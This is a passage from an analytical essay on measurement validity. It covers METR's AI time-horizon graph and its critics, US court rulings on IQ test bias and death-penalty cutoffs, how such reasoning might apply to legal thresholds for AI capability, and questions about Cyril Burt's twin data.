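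Finally, METR plotted the horizons against the models' release dates, on a scale where each doubling takes up the same height, and fitted a straight line. The horizon rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for its o3 in 2025. On the fitted line, it doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the release dates play no part in calculating the horizons. The method therefore did not build in the exponential growth.

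### Running out of long tasks

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In the note for METR, the author admits having no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. The model could already do so many of the tasks that few were left for locating its limit.

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the collection to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But it had measured how long humans took for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The horizon of Opus 4.5 rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, with a narrower interval of 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. The new mix of tasks also made progress look faster. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while those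 for recent models rose.

Models soon outgrew the larger collection too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In January Cotra, who now works at METR, had guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March that already seemed much too low. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

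METR's latest results are from 20 November 2026. In the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also say that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

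The update also includes tasks that require judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports the results. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, although ratings for the newest models had risen within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

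### How people used the graph

The New York Times called METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire" and compared the graph to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Nguyen and Fithian, who collect these examples, make the plausible guess that the graph also convinced many people that investments in AI would pay off.

Forecasters relied on the graph more openly. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*. After METR's January update, the post *METR Time Horizons* argued that the faster trend suggested a median of three years until artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. A month later, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard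 to measure* (2026) said the mood among people who follow AI had gone from feverish to panicked.

People worried about catastrophe also used the graph. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared it to the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide that helped orient climate policy, and suggested it could do the same for AI risk. Nguyen and Fithian credit the graph with helping start a campaign to slow AI development, whose supporters included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and US Senator Bernie Sanders. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a wide-ranging review of the science.

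According to Witkin, people who share the graph on social media often suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that carries the graph, says an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. Most jobs involve dealing with other people and have goals that software cannot score. The horizon also describes mainly software tasks, and the people METR timed were closer to new hires than to experienced staff. As with heritability, each step in an argument from the score to a policy needs its own evidence.

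METR took some of those steps itself. Kwa and colleagues opened their paper with the possibility that AI systems might develop weapons or copy themselves beyond human control. They also calculated that, if the trend continued, the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Such dates depend mainly on how fast the horizon doubles. Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 320 minutes, was five doublings short of a working month. Five doublings take 2.8 years at the original rate of one every 207 days, but only 1.2 years at the rate of one every 89 days that METR's January update gave for models since 2024.

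### Witkin's case against the graph

Witkin thinks the graph can't be fixed, mainly because of how METR measured the human times. Most of the tasks longer than a minute came from a collection called HCAST, for which 140 engineers made 563 attempts. METR recruited these engineers mainly through its employees' professional networks. The time horizon paper used 286 successful attempts, or around three per task, many of them by the same people. Witkin argues that nobody can generalise from so few people, drawn from one social circle, to software engineers, let alone to "humans".

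METR also paid these engineers $50 to $100 an hour, so those who took longer earned more. It offered bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest, but only one person per task could win the speed bonus. Witkin argues that it still made financial sense for most of the others to go slowly. This is a flaw in a study of how long tasks take, though nobody has measured how much it slowed people down.

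He has better evidence that the engineers were slow because the work was unfamiliar. METR's staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR also gave outside contractors some problems from its own code, and the engineers who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times faster. If a task takes a contractor five hours and an expert one hour, a five-hour horizon exaggerates how much of the expert's work the model can do.

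METR answers that a model also starts without knowing the code, so a newcomer is the fairer comparison. Kwa and colleagues found that models' success on these problems matched what the contractors' times predicted. But an employer deciding whether to replace an experienced engineer needs the comparison Witkin asks for.

Witkin also objects that the tasks were contaminated. About 34% of all HCAST tasks had public solutions. He identified 35 of the 46 families of similar tasks that METR had used. Of those 35, eleven had public solutions and another ten had public tasks. He concludes that models had probably memorised some of the answers.

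METR later tested for memorised answers on the expanded collection, about 15% of which is public. Leaving out the public tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and the drop came almost entirely from a few long research tasks of a kind the model does well on elsewhere. The evidence for memorised answers is therefore weak, but a handful of tasks accounted for nearly five hours of the model's reported horizon.

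Finally, Witkin argues that the tasks are too tidy. Kwa and colleagues had rated them on 16 kinds of "messiness" found in real work, such as scarce resources or surroundings that change during the task. On the messier half, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time, which Witkin thinks should have been METR's main result. It is important, but those models date from early 2025 or before, and a success rate cannot simply replace a time horizon because it depends on the length of the tasks in that half.

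### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

METR concedes much of this criticism. In its list of limitations, one of the method's authors writes that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Benchmark designers tend to pick tasks that models may manage within a year or two, which may bias the selection. Any task that software can score can also be used to train models, so benchmarks tend to overstate their abilities. METR ignored failed human attempts, and using ordinary averages would have lengthened the human times by about 25%. A 50% horizon is also a poor guide to what an employer should delegate, since some work is worth automating only if the success rate is above 98%.

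The note for METR nevertheless defends the slope. If every human completion time were ten times too long, every horizon would be too, and correcting the error would lower the whole line without making it less steep. A tenfold error equals 3.3 doublings, so at 207 days per doubling, the correction would delay any milestone by slightly under two years.

Witkin replies that the errors vary by task. An expert can hardly save time on a ten-second task but might finish a long one in a fraction of the contractor's time. More accurate human times would then reduce the estimates for long tasks most and flatten the curve. Contamination also raises success rates on only some tasks. METR's confidence interval doesn't cover these errors, because METR calculates it by resampling the tasks and the models' attempts while treating the human times as exact.

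He is right in principle, but a rough calculation suggests that the long-run trend would hold. An increase from two seconds to 110 minutes is 3,300-fold, or 11.7 doublings. If the two-second figure were correct but the 110-minute figure were five times too high, the true growth would be 9.4 doublings, and the doubling time would rise from 207 days to about 260. Even an 18-fold error, the largest gap between contractors and maintainers, would raise it only to about 320 days.

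The recent trend is more sensitive to measurement error because it covers a smaller range. In the January update, the horizon grew from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, a factor of 91. If the top figure were five times too high, the post-2023 doubling time would be about 200 days instead of 131. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised a similar concern. Most of the longer tasks have no measured human completion times, so a consistent mistake in estimating those times could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

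In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend to include the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the hardest tasks to the strongest engineers. If it had, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the graph would understate progress, the opposite of what Witkin expects.

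| Objection | Effect on the level | Effect on the slope |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay and unfamiliar work | Makes horizons too long | Small, unless the error grows with task length |
| Few human times for long tasks | Makes the newest horizons very uncertain | Could distort the recent trend |
| Public solutions | May make horizons too long | Exaggerates growth if newer models have seen more of them |
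| Tidy tasks | Overstates ability at real work | Small within METR's tasks, disputed for real work |

The last row is now the most contested. Kwa and colleagues found that performance was improving at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves of their tasks. But software could score even the messier tasks.

Late in 2026, OpenAI and Google published data on how their own staff use AI. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these data with horizons extrapolated from METR's results. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied, so Naam's objection applies to the horizons' growth rate as well as their length. These comparisons call for caution because Naam converted the models' scores on a different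 index into horizons instead of using METR's measurements of them, and because a few months is a short time to establish a trend.

Even if the slope is correct, exponential growth in the time horizon doesn't show that ability is growing exponentially or settle what it would mean for ability to double. Nguyen and Fithian used item response theory to estimate how hard each task was for AI, instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. They found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that AI ability has no scale on which every step represents the same amount of improvement.

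### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Its software had applied regularisation, a common technique that penalises extreme values, to the steepness β. The penalty made every curve slightly shallower than the data justified.

For the strongest models, a shallower curve meant a longer horizon. None of METR's tasks is longer than 30 hours, so the data provide little evidence of where these models' success falls to 50%, and the estimate depends heavily on the curve's slope, β. If a model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is about 7 hours with a β of 0.7 and about 10 hours with a β of 0.6. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The 50% horizons of earlier models changed less, though their 80% horizons moved more.

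METR then published an analysis of other possible errors in its time horizons. When the analyst changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The better results lowered the horizon because the curve no longer flattened to fit occasional failures on trivial tasks. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Allowing for errors in the human times might lower the best models' horizons by another 30%, though the analyst could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Most of the alternative estimates were within METR's confidence intervals, but most were lower than the original estimates, so 12 hours was probably too high.

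METR's critics relied heavily on material METR had published. Witkin used its public code repository to identify the task families, and used the paper's appendix to find how fast the maintainers worked and how much time was spent reading instructions. Nguyen and Fithian used its data to build a model that predicts AI successes and failures better than METR's curves do. METR also benefited from this openness. ErnestScribbler used the same data to confirm that the doubling time was robust, and that finding is more persuasive coming from an outsider.

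The dispute has narrowed as a result. METR's own staff warn against taking any single horizon literally, and reanalyses of its data have not overturned the long-run growth on its tasks, though Witkin still rejects the whole graph. He also objects that METR's announcements described the measure as the length of tasks AI agents can complete, while much of the evidence about whose times were used to measure that length was in an appendix. People who repost a graph rarely include the appendix. Some of the data are still missing, and ErnestScribbler has had to ask METR for more to test whether stronger engineers did the harder tasks.

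## Test bias in court

A judge has to reach a decision that binds even people who read the evidence differently, while METR and its critics can disagree about a graph indefinitely. American courts have been judging mental tests since at least 1967, when a federal judge abolished ability tracks in the Washington, D.C., schools, partly because they relied on such tests. Some later cases concerned test bias, a systematic error that makes the same score mean different things for different groups. Others concerned prisoners whose IQ scores were close to the cutoff used to decide whether a state may execute them.

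### Measuring the person for the job

Until 1965, Duke Power employed Black workers at its Dan River plant in North Carolina only in the labour department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs elsewhere in the plant. The Civil Rights Act made this illegal, and on the day it took effect, the company added two tests, one of general intelligence and one of mechanical comprehension, to the high school diploma it already required in its better departments.

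In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the company. The justices did not dispute the lower courts' finding of no intent to discriminate. But the company's diploma and test requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and it had not shown that the requirements were related to the work. Employees hired under the old rules, without diplomas or test scores, were doing their jobs satisfactorily. The Court held that tests must "measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

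Under *Griggs*, an employer may use a test that produces unequal results only if it can show that the test is valid for that particular use. A company could therefore lose its case even with an excellent intelligence test.

### *Larry P. v. Riles*

In 1971 the parents of six Black schoolchildren in San Francisco sued over special classes for children whom California called "educable mentally retarded". These classes did not teach the skills children needed to return to ordinary classes. Black children made up 10% of the state's students but 25% of those in the special classes. Within seven months, federal judge Robert Peckham restricted the use of IQ tests in San Francisco, and in 1974 he extended the order to the whole state. The full trial began in 1977 and produced more than 10,000 pages of transcript.

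Peckham (1979), in *Larry P. v. Riles*, began with the unequal test results. On the revised Wechsler test for children, Black children aged six to ten averaged 88 and white children 103. California had placed children in the special classes if they scored more than two standard deviations below the mean, or below an IQ of about 70. About 15% of Black children scored that low, compared with about 2% of all children.

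He then considered what caused the gap and found little evidence for a genetic explanation, which the state's own superintendent of schools called "reprehensible". Poverty could not account for all of the gap either, because Black children still scored lower than white children of similar social status. That left cultural bias as the remaining explanation. The publishers had developed the tests on white children, and when they later added minority children to their comparison samples, they hardly changed the questions. They had once revised the Stanford-Binet, the other main test, because boys and girls scored differently, but had never tried to do the same for race.

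Peckham also looked at some of the test content. In a study of 2,000 Black and 2,000 white children, the gap was about 12 IQ points on vocabulary but only 2 points on a coding task. One Wechsler question asked what a child should do if a smaller child hit them. The approved answer was not to hit back, and Black six- and seven-year-olds missed it more than twice as often as white children. Peckham wrote that only a cultural difference could explain this.

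California replied that the tests predicted success at school, whatever the reason for the scores, and that children who were going to fail needed different teaching. Peckham answered that nobody had validated the tests for placing children more or less permanently in "dead-end" classes, which was how the state used them. He banned using them to place Black children in those classes. Wade (1980), in *Racial Discrimination in IQ Testing*, notes that the state could still ask the court to approve a test, but that Peckham gave no guidelines for approval.

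The ruling's argument about validation is stronger than its argument about cultural bias. Even if a score predicts poor marks, it doesn't show that a child will learn more in a class with no way out. Peckham's case for cultural bias relies largely on ruling out other causes, and he considered only a few. A group's high failure rate on one question is also weak evidence of bias, because a group that averages a full standard deviation lower on the whole test will miss most questions more often.

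California had suspended IQ testing for these placements in January 1975, so the court had partial evidence of what happened without it. In the 20 districts with most of the state's Black students, the Black share of placements fell from 50% to 46%. An expert testified that the drop was too large to be chance, but Peckham admitted that the data did not allow firm conclusions. If the figures are right, suspending the tests removed only a small part of the imbalance, and teachers' referrals and other judgments must have produced much of the rest.

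### *PASE v. Hannon*

Nine months later, a federal judge in Chicago decided a very similar case the other way. Black children made up 62% of the city's public school students and 82% of the 13,225 children in its classes for the "educable mentally handicapped". The two children named in the suit had spent several years in these classes before a new assessment found that they had normal intelligence and treatable learning disabilities. Two of the psychologists who testified against the tests, Leon Kamin and George Albee, had also testified in California.

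Grady (1980), in *Parents in Action on Special Ed. (PASE) v. Hannon*, was unimpressed by the experts on either side. He thought some of their opinions came from "doctrinaire commitment to a preconceived idea". Only one witness had tried to show bias in particular questions, and Grady doubted that any of the dozen or so lawyers had read the tests. He therefore read them himself, went through the questions in his ruling, and printed the approved answers.

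One question was "What does the stomach do?" The witness, Robert Williams, said that many Black children answered that it growls, because many came from poor families and did not have enough to eat. Grady agreed that it would be unfair to give no credit for this answer, but noted that the manual let examiners accept answers as good as those listed. Williams also objected that a question about who discovered America was insulting to Native American children. Grady replied that Williams had not explained how it disadvantaged Black children compared with white children.

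Grady found eight suspect questions on the two Wechsler tests and one on the Stanford-Binet. He let Chicago keep the tests, ruling that nine questions would not change a child's score significantly and that psychologists also considered other evidence before placing a child.

Grady's method lets anyone check his reasoning against the questions, but reading a question does not show how children answer it. A question that looks unfair can cause no unusual difficulty, and one that looks harmless can confuse one group for reasons a judge might not guess. Sipperly (1981), in *Discrimination Law—Standardized Testing*, objected that Grady had relied on his personal knowledge and had examined the tests instead of Chicago's use of them. Nobody had validated the tests for assigning children to these classes.

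The two judges reached opposite results largely because they put the burden of proof on different sides. Peckham required the state to show that the tests were valid for placement, while Grady required the parents to show that the questions were biased. The evidence was poor on both points, so the side with the burden was likely to lose.

The experts in both courts did agree that IQ tests do not measure a fixed, inborn capacity. In California, even a manager at the company that published the Stanford-Binet testified that nobody in the business believed they did.

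### What became of the California ban

A federal appeals court upheld Peckham's ban in 1984 by two votes to one (Foster, 1984). The court did not accept that California had discriminated on purpose (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Larry P. v. Riles*), but the ban did not depend on intent.

Two years later, both sides asked Peckham to modify his order. The new version barred public schools from giving an IQ test to any Black child referred for special education, for any kind of class. Black children could still take one for a gifted programme. Hilliard, who had testified in the original trial, defended the ban in *Conflicting Ideas on the Banning of Intelligence Tests* (1987), arguing that there was no evidence that the tests benefited children.

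Some Black parents wanted their children tested, perhaps to find out why they were struggling, but schools had to refuse because of the children's race. A group of these parents sued in 1988. Walsh (1992) reports in *Parents May Seek I.Q. Tests of Black Students in California* that Peckham lifted the extension on 31 August 1992. He ruled that it had violated the parents' right to due process because it went beyond what the original trial had established.

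Peckham's 1979 ban stayed in force, although California had by then officially abolished the classes it covered. He ordered a hearing on whether the state had any modern equivalents. In 1994 an appeals court upheld the parents' victory, but the state education department told schools in 1992 and again in 1997 that it would still follow the prohibition on testing Black students. Those instructions have gone further than the surviving court order, which covers the abolished classes. In October 2023 California's association of school psychologists was still updating its guidance on the subject.

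In the 1986 extension, two opponents, the state and the lawyers for the original families, agreed on a procedure that also bound parents who had no part in the agreement. The extension was therefore less of a success for credibility than it seemed.

### What psychometricians mean by bias

Peckham wrote that an unbiased test "should yield the same pattern of scores when administered to different groups". Psychometricians, who study mental measurement, reject this definition. Bathroom scales show that men weigh more than women on average, but this does not make the scales biased. Psychometricians look for bias by checking whether the same score means the same thing for members of both groups.

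One method uses something outside the test, such as later grades or job performance. For each group, the researcher fits a regression line:

predicted outcome = a + b × score

If a and b are the same for both groups, a given score predicts the same outcome for everyone, and the test has no predictive bias. Suppose instead that white children who score 85 later average 60 in their school exams, while Black children who score 85 average 65. A school that used one line for everyone would underestimate the Black children's exam results, and the test would be biased against them.

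American studies of college grades and job performance have more often found the reverse, with a single line predicting slightly better results for Black people than they go on to achieve. This doesn't necessarily mean that the test favours them. Random error in the test can produce the same pattern. The best estimate of a person's true score moves the observed score towards the average of their group:

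estimated true score = group average + reliability × (observed score − group average)

If a test has a reliability of 0.9 and two groups average 85 and 100, someone in the lower group who scores 85 has an estimated true score of 85. For someone in the higher group with the same score, the estimate is 100 − 0.9 × 15 = 86.5. The second person will tend to do slightly better later, even if every question is fair.

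The other method looks at single questions. Researchers match test-takers from two groups on overall score, then compare how often the matched people get the question right. Imagine a question with these results:

| Overall score | Group A, correct answers | Group B, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 of 20 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| High | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Everyone | 72 of 100 (72%) | 48 of 100 (48%) |

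The pass rates differ by 24 percentage points, but among low scorers the two groups pass at the same rate, and the same is true among high scorers. The whole gap arises because a larger share of group A are high scorers, so matching people by score gives no sign that this question is biased.

A 1984 legal settlement used the raw gap instead. The Golden Rule Insurance Company had sued Illinois and the Educational Testing Service (ETS) over an exam for insurance agents. ETS agreed to give preference to questions that at least 40% of Black test-takers and at least 40% of white test-takers answered correctly, with a gap of no more than 15 percentage points between the two groups. The question in the table would not meet these criteria.

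Another question could satisfy the settlement's rule and be worse. Suppose that 60% of low scorers and 65% of high scorers in group A answer it correctly, compared with 50% and 55% in group B. The overall pass rates are 64% and 51%, a gap of 13 points, so the settlement would favour this question. Yet people in group B do 10 points worse on it than people in group A with the same overall score. The question also barely separates high scorers from low scorers, as an exam is meant to do. The president of ETS later called the settlement a mistake.

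Matching also has a weakness, because the overall score used to match people comes from the same test. If every question puts one group at the same disadvantage, the matched groups are not equal in ability and no single question stands out. Researchers need the regression method to detect this bias, and that method depends on having a fair outcome to predict.

### Jensen's conclusion and the replies

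Jensen reviewed studies of both kinds in his book *Bias in Mental Testing*, published in 1980, the year of Grady's ruling. He concluded that the most widely used tests were not biased, by the statistical definition, against native-born, English-speaking minorities in the United States. He did not claim that the absence of bias showed what caused the differences in scores.

Critics replied that the outcomes could themselves be biased. If teachers underrate Black pupils, a test that predicts their grades accurately may reproduce the teachers' prejudice. This objection is reasonable for grades and supervisors' ratings, but weaker where researchers have objective measures of performance, such as samples of a person's work.

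A test can be free of predictive bias and still make more mistakes about one group. Suppose that in each of two groups, 80% of people who pass a test would succeed in a job, as would 30% of those who fail it. In group A, 60 of 100 people pass. Of the people who would succeed, 48 pass and 12 fail, so the test rejects 20% of the capable people. In group B, only 30 of 100 pass. Now 24 capable people pass and 21 fail, so the test rejects 47% of them. An employer can truthfully say that a pass means the same for both groups, even though capable applicants from group B are more likely to be rejected. Better statistics cannot remove this conflict as long as the groups' pass rates differ, though a federal job test later tried to deal with it by adjusting scores by race.

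Jensen's conclusion also does not answer Peckham's question about validation. A test may predict grades equally well for Black and white children without showing that children in either group will benefit from a special class. Jensen's statistical case was stronger than Peckham's reasoning about bias, but the findings in his book would not by themselves justify a school's placements.

### A score of 71

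The death penalty cases are about error in an individual's score. Freddie Lee Hall, who was on death row in Florida, had taken nine IQ tests in 40 years and scored between 60 and 80. The sentencing court excluded the two scores below 70, which left 71 as his lowest. Florida required a score of 70 or below before a prisoner could present any other evidence of intellectual disability, so it refused to hear Hall's other evidence.

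In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hall v. Florida* (2014), five of the nine justices ruled this unconstitutional. They relied on the standard error of measurement, which describes how much a person's score would vary over many equivalent tests:

standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

The standard error of measurement for most IQ tests is about 2.5 points. A score of 71 therefore gives a range of 68.5 to 73.5 with 68% confidence, or about 66 to 76 with 95% confidence. Florida used a scientific measurement but ignored its imprecision.

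The ruling required Florida to consider other evidence when a score, like Hall's 71, was within the margin of error of the cutoff of 70, especially how well the person had coped with everyday life. Hall's teachers had repeatedly described him as intellectually disabled. In 2017 the Court applied the same reasoning to a Texas prisoner whose score of 74 meant a range of 69 to 79 once the margin of error was included.

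The margin depends on which kinds of error the tester chooses to count, even though the Court called the standard error "a statistical fact". The justices listed health, practice, the examiner's manner and lucky guesses among the reasons a score might vary. But publishers usually calculate the standard error from how consistently people answer within one sitting, which misses differences between days. Using the WAIS-5's retest correlation of 0.93 instead gives a standard error of 4 points, so a score of 71 would mean a range of roughly 63 to 79.

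### Five scores and no rule

Joseph Smith, an Alabama prisoner convicted of murder, had scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74 on IQ tests. All five scores were above 70, but the error range for the 72 went as low as 69. A federal trial court called it a close case, considered how Smith functioned in daily life, and found him intellectually disabled. Alabama appealed, and the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether and how judges may consider the cumulative effect of several scores.

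The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) consists of a one-sentence order of 21 May dismissing the case and separate opinions from justices who disagreed about what a ruling should have contained. The vote was 5–4, according to the States Newsroom's *U.S. Supreme Court upholds ruling sparing Alabama death row inmate from execution* (2026). The lower court's decision stands, so Alabama may not execute Smith, but other courts still have no rule for handling multiple IQ scores.

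Justice Sonia Sotomayor defended the dismissal and the trial court's "holistic" approach, in which experts consider every score with its error range, along with everything else known about the person. She pointed out that none of the three experts in the case, including Alabama's, had combined the scores mathematically. No state legislature or federal appeals court had required it, either.

Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought this left too much to whichever expert the judge believed. He said experts could calculate a composite score, take the median if they lacked the data for a composite, or judge where the scores clustered. If a sound method put the prisoner's IQ above 70, he thought the court could reject the claim without considering anything else. Sotomayor replied that judging where scores cluster also depends on the expert.

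Smith's median is 74, which would defeat his claim. The composite is less clear. It measures how unusual it is to do badly on all the tests together, and for k tests with an average correlation of r it is:

composite = 100 + (sum of each score's difference from 100) / √(k + k(k − 1)r)

Smith's differences add up to −127. If the five tests correlate at 0.9, his composite is 73.5. With a standard error of 3 points on each test, the 95% range is 70.8 to 76.3, and Smith loses under Alito's rule. If the tests correlate at 0.8, the composite is 72.3, the range is 69.4 to 75.2, and he can continue. Both correlations are plausible for full IQ tests. The most rigorous method on Alito's list could therefore give either result, depending on the correlation, which nobody discussed at the trial.

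The composite is lower than Smith's average of 74.6 because scoring in the mid-70s five times is rarer than doing it once. This supports the argument, in a brief from the American professional association for intellectual disabilities, that a person with several scores near the boundary may have a true ability below what any of them indicates. Alito argued the opposite, that the higher scores are more trustworthy because tiredness, anxiety and lack of effort can only lower a result. That is plausible for those errors, but lucky guesses, practice and outdated comparison samples raise scores.

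No formula can remove an error that all the tests share. In *Hall*, the U.S. Supreme Court had already warned that a flawed test, or one given badly in the same way each time, can produce similar scores. Courts therefore have good reason to look beyond the scores in a close case. Alito's complaint is also fair, because a judge who may weigh everything can reach almost any result. States could limit that discretion by choosing a method of combining scores before the next case, while still letting prisoners near the line present other evidence.

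A month after *Hamm*, the Court declined to hear the case of Victor Saldaño, a Texas prisoner with four IQ scores. Totenberg (2026), in *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case*, reports that he will probably be executed, even though experts for both the defence and the state had concluded that he was ineligible for execution. Agreement between opposing experts makes a measurement about as credible as it can be.

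### A capability score near a threshold

Courts may soon face similar questions about AI. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Capability evaluations would be obvious evidence, and the developer's lawyers would have a strong incentive to challenge them.

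The reasoning in *Griggs* suggests asking how the evaluation relates to the decision. A high score on a set of hacking tasks may show that a model can find weaknesses in software, but a capability score alone cannot show that a catastrophe is imminent. The government would also need evidence about who can use the model, what its safeguards prevent and how well the targets can defend themselves.

Measurement error is a bigger problem for AI evaluations than for IQ tests. METR's interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Suppose a law restricted models with a horizon above 16 hours. Whether the government had to prove that the model was over the limit or the company had to prove that it was under, the side with the burden of proof would probably lose, because the interval extends far in both directions. The same measurement would support opposite rulings, as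 the evidence on IQ tests did in California and Illinois. The leaked bill puts the burden on the government.

A legislature could instead follow *Hall* and use the threshold to decide when a closer look is necessary. If a model's error range included the threshold, the model would have to undergo further tests, and the court would consider records of how people had used it. This works only if the range accounts for the important errors, but METR's interval left out errors in the human completion times and in the choice of curve.

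Several evaluations of one model would raise the problem in *Hamm* of how to combine multiple scores. Alito's argument for trusting the higher scores has some force here, because poor prompts, missing tools or too few attempts can all hide what a model can do. But contamination raises scores, so a rule that always took the highest would sometimes punish a company because its model had seen the answers. Evaluations that share tasks or software also share errors, so five of them may provide little more evidence than one. Whoever writes the law should decide how to combine the results before anyone knows what they are.

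Matching could help a court assess a claim of contamination. An expert could compare models with similar overall scores and check whether one does unusually well on questions whose answers are public. As with human test-takers, a difference would be a reason to investigate the questions but would not prove what caused it.

Grady could read a question about the stomach and form a view, but few judges could tell whether an eight-hour programming task is a fair test of an AI model. They would depend on experts, and the best-informed experts may work for the company that built the model. Federal judges can appoint their own experts, so they at least need not choose between two sets of paid witnesses.

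Time may be the greatest obstacle. Peckham ruled almost eight years after the suit was filed, and the Chicago case took six years. An AI company might replace the disputed model several times in that period. But Peckham issued his first order within seven months, before any trial, and it restricted the tests in San Francisco while the case continued. A court asked to stop a model's release would probably have to decide at that early stage, before the other side's experts could repeat the evaluation.

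## Raw data and test questions that outsiders can inspect

Experts who want to repeat an evaluation need the raw data, such as each person's answers or each model's attempts, to check the calculations. They also need the questions, to judge whether the test was fair and the official answers were correct. METR published much of its data and code, and its critics used them to find weaknesses. But publishing data can violate the privacy of the people it describes, and publishing questions can spoil a test because future test-takers can learn the answers.

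### Cyril Burt's twins

For much of the twentieth century, Cyril Burt was the most influential psychologist in British education. He worked for London's schools from 1913, later held the chair of psychology at University College London, and was knighted in 1946. He was also a committed eugenicist who wanted to improve the population through selective breeding. After retiring in about 1950, he published the twin studies that Jensen later relied on.

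Burt's strongest evidence came from identical twins who had grown up apart. If the twins' homes have nothing in common, upbringing can't make their scores alike, so the correlation between the scores is itself an estimate of heritability:

r (identical twins reared apart) = h²

*Notes on Cyril Burt and Scientific Fraud*, written for an NYU course, points out that separated twins usually go to similar homes, which makes this estimate too high. The bigger problem with Burt's studies was that he reported more and more twins over the years, while the correlations on a group intelligence test hardly changed.

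| Year | Separated pairs | Correlation, reared apart | Correlation, reared together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 15 | 0.77 | not reported |
| 1955 | 21 | 0.771 | 0.944 (83 pairs) |
| 1958, under the name J. Conway | 42 | 0.778 | 0.936 |
| 1966 | 53 | 0.771 | 0.944 (95 pairs) |

Leon Kamin, a psychologist at Princeton, began drawing attention to these figures in 1972. The correlations should have changed when Burt added new twins. A rough calculation suggests that adding 32 pairs of separated twins to the original 21 would typically move a correlation of 0.771 by about 0.07, and that the chance of getting the same three decimals again is about 1 in 170. For twins reared together, where Burt added only 12 pairs to 83, the chance is about 1 in 11. These odds slightly overstate the coincidence, because Kamin picked out the figures that matched. Other figures did change. For example, the correlation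 for separated twins on a test that Burt gave individually rose from 0.843 to 0.863.

Kamin concluded that Burt's numbers were "simply not worthy of our current scientific attention". He also complained that Burt had not identified the tests. The Skeptic's *Cyril Burt Reconsidered* similarly criticizes Burt for giving no clear details of who had found and assessed the twins, or when and how.

In 1976 the journalist Oliver Gillie publicly accused Burt of fraud in *The Sunday Times*. He had tried to trace Conway and Margaret Howard, whose names were on some of the twin papers, and found no record of either at the University of London. Burt had told his secretary that both women emigrated before 1950, before most of their supposed work with him. *Rethinking Psychology gone wrong* (Chamarette, 2025) explains that Burt had almost complete control of the journal that published the papers bearing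 their names.

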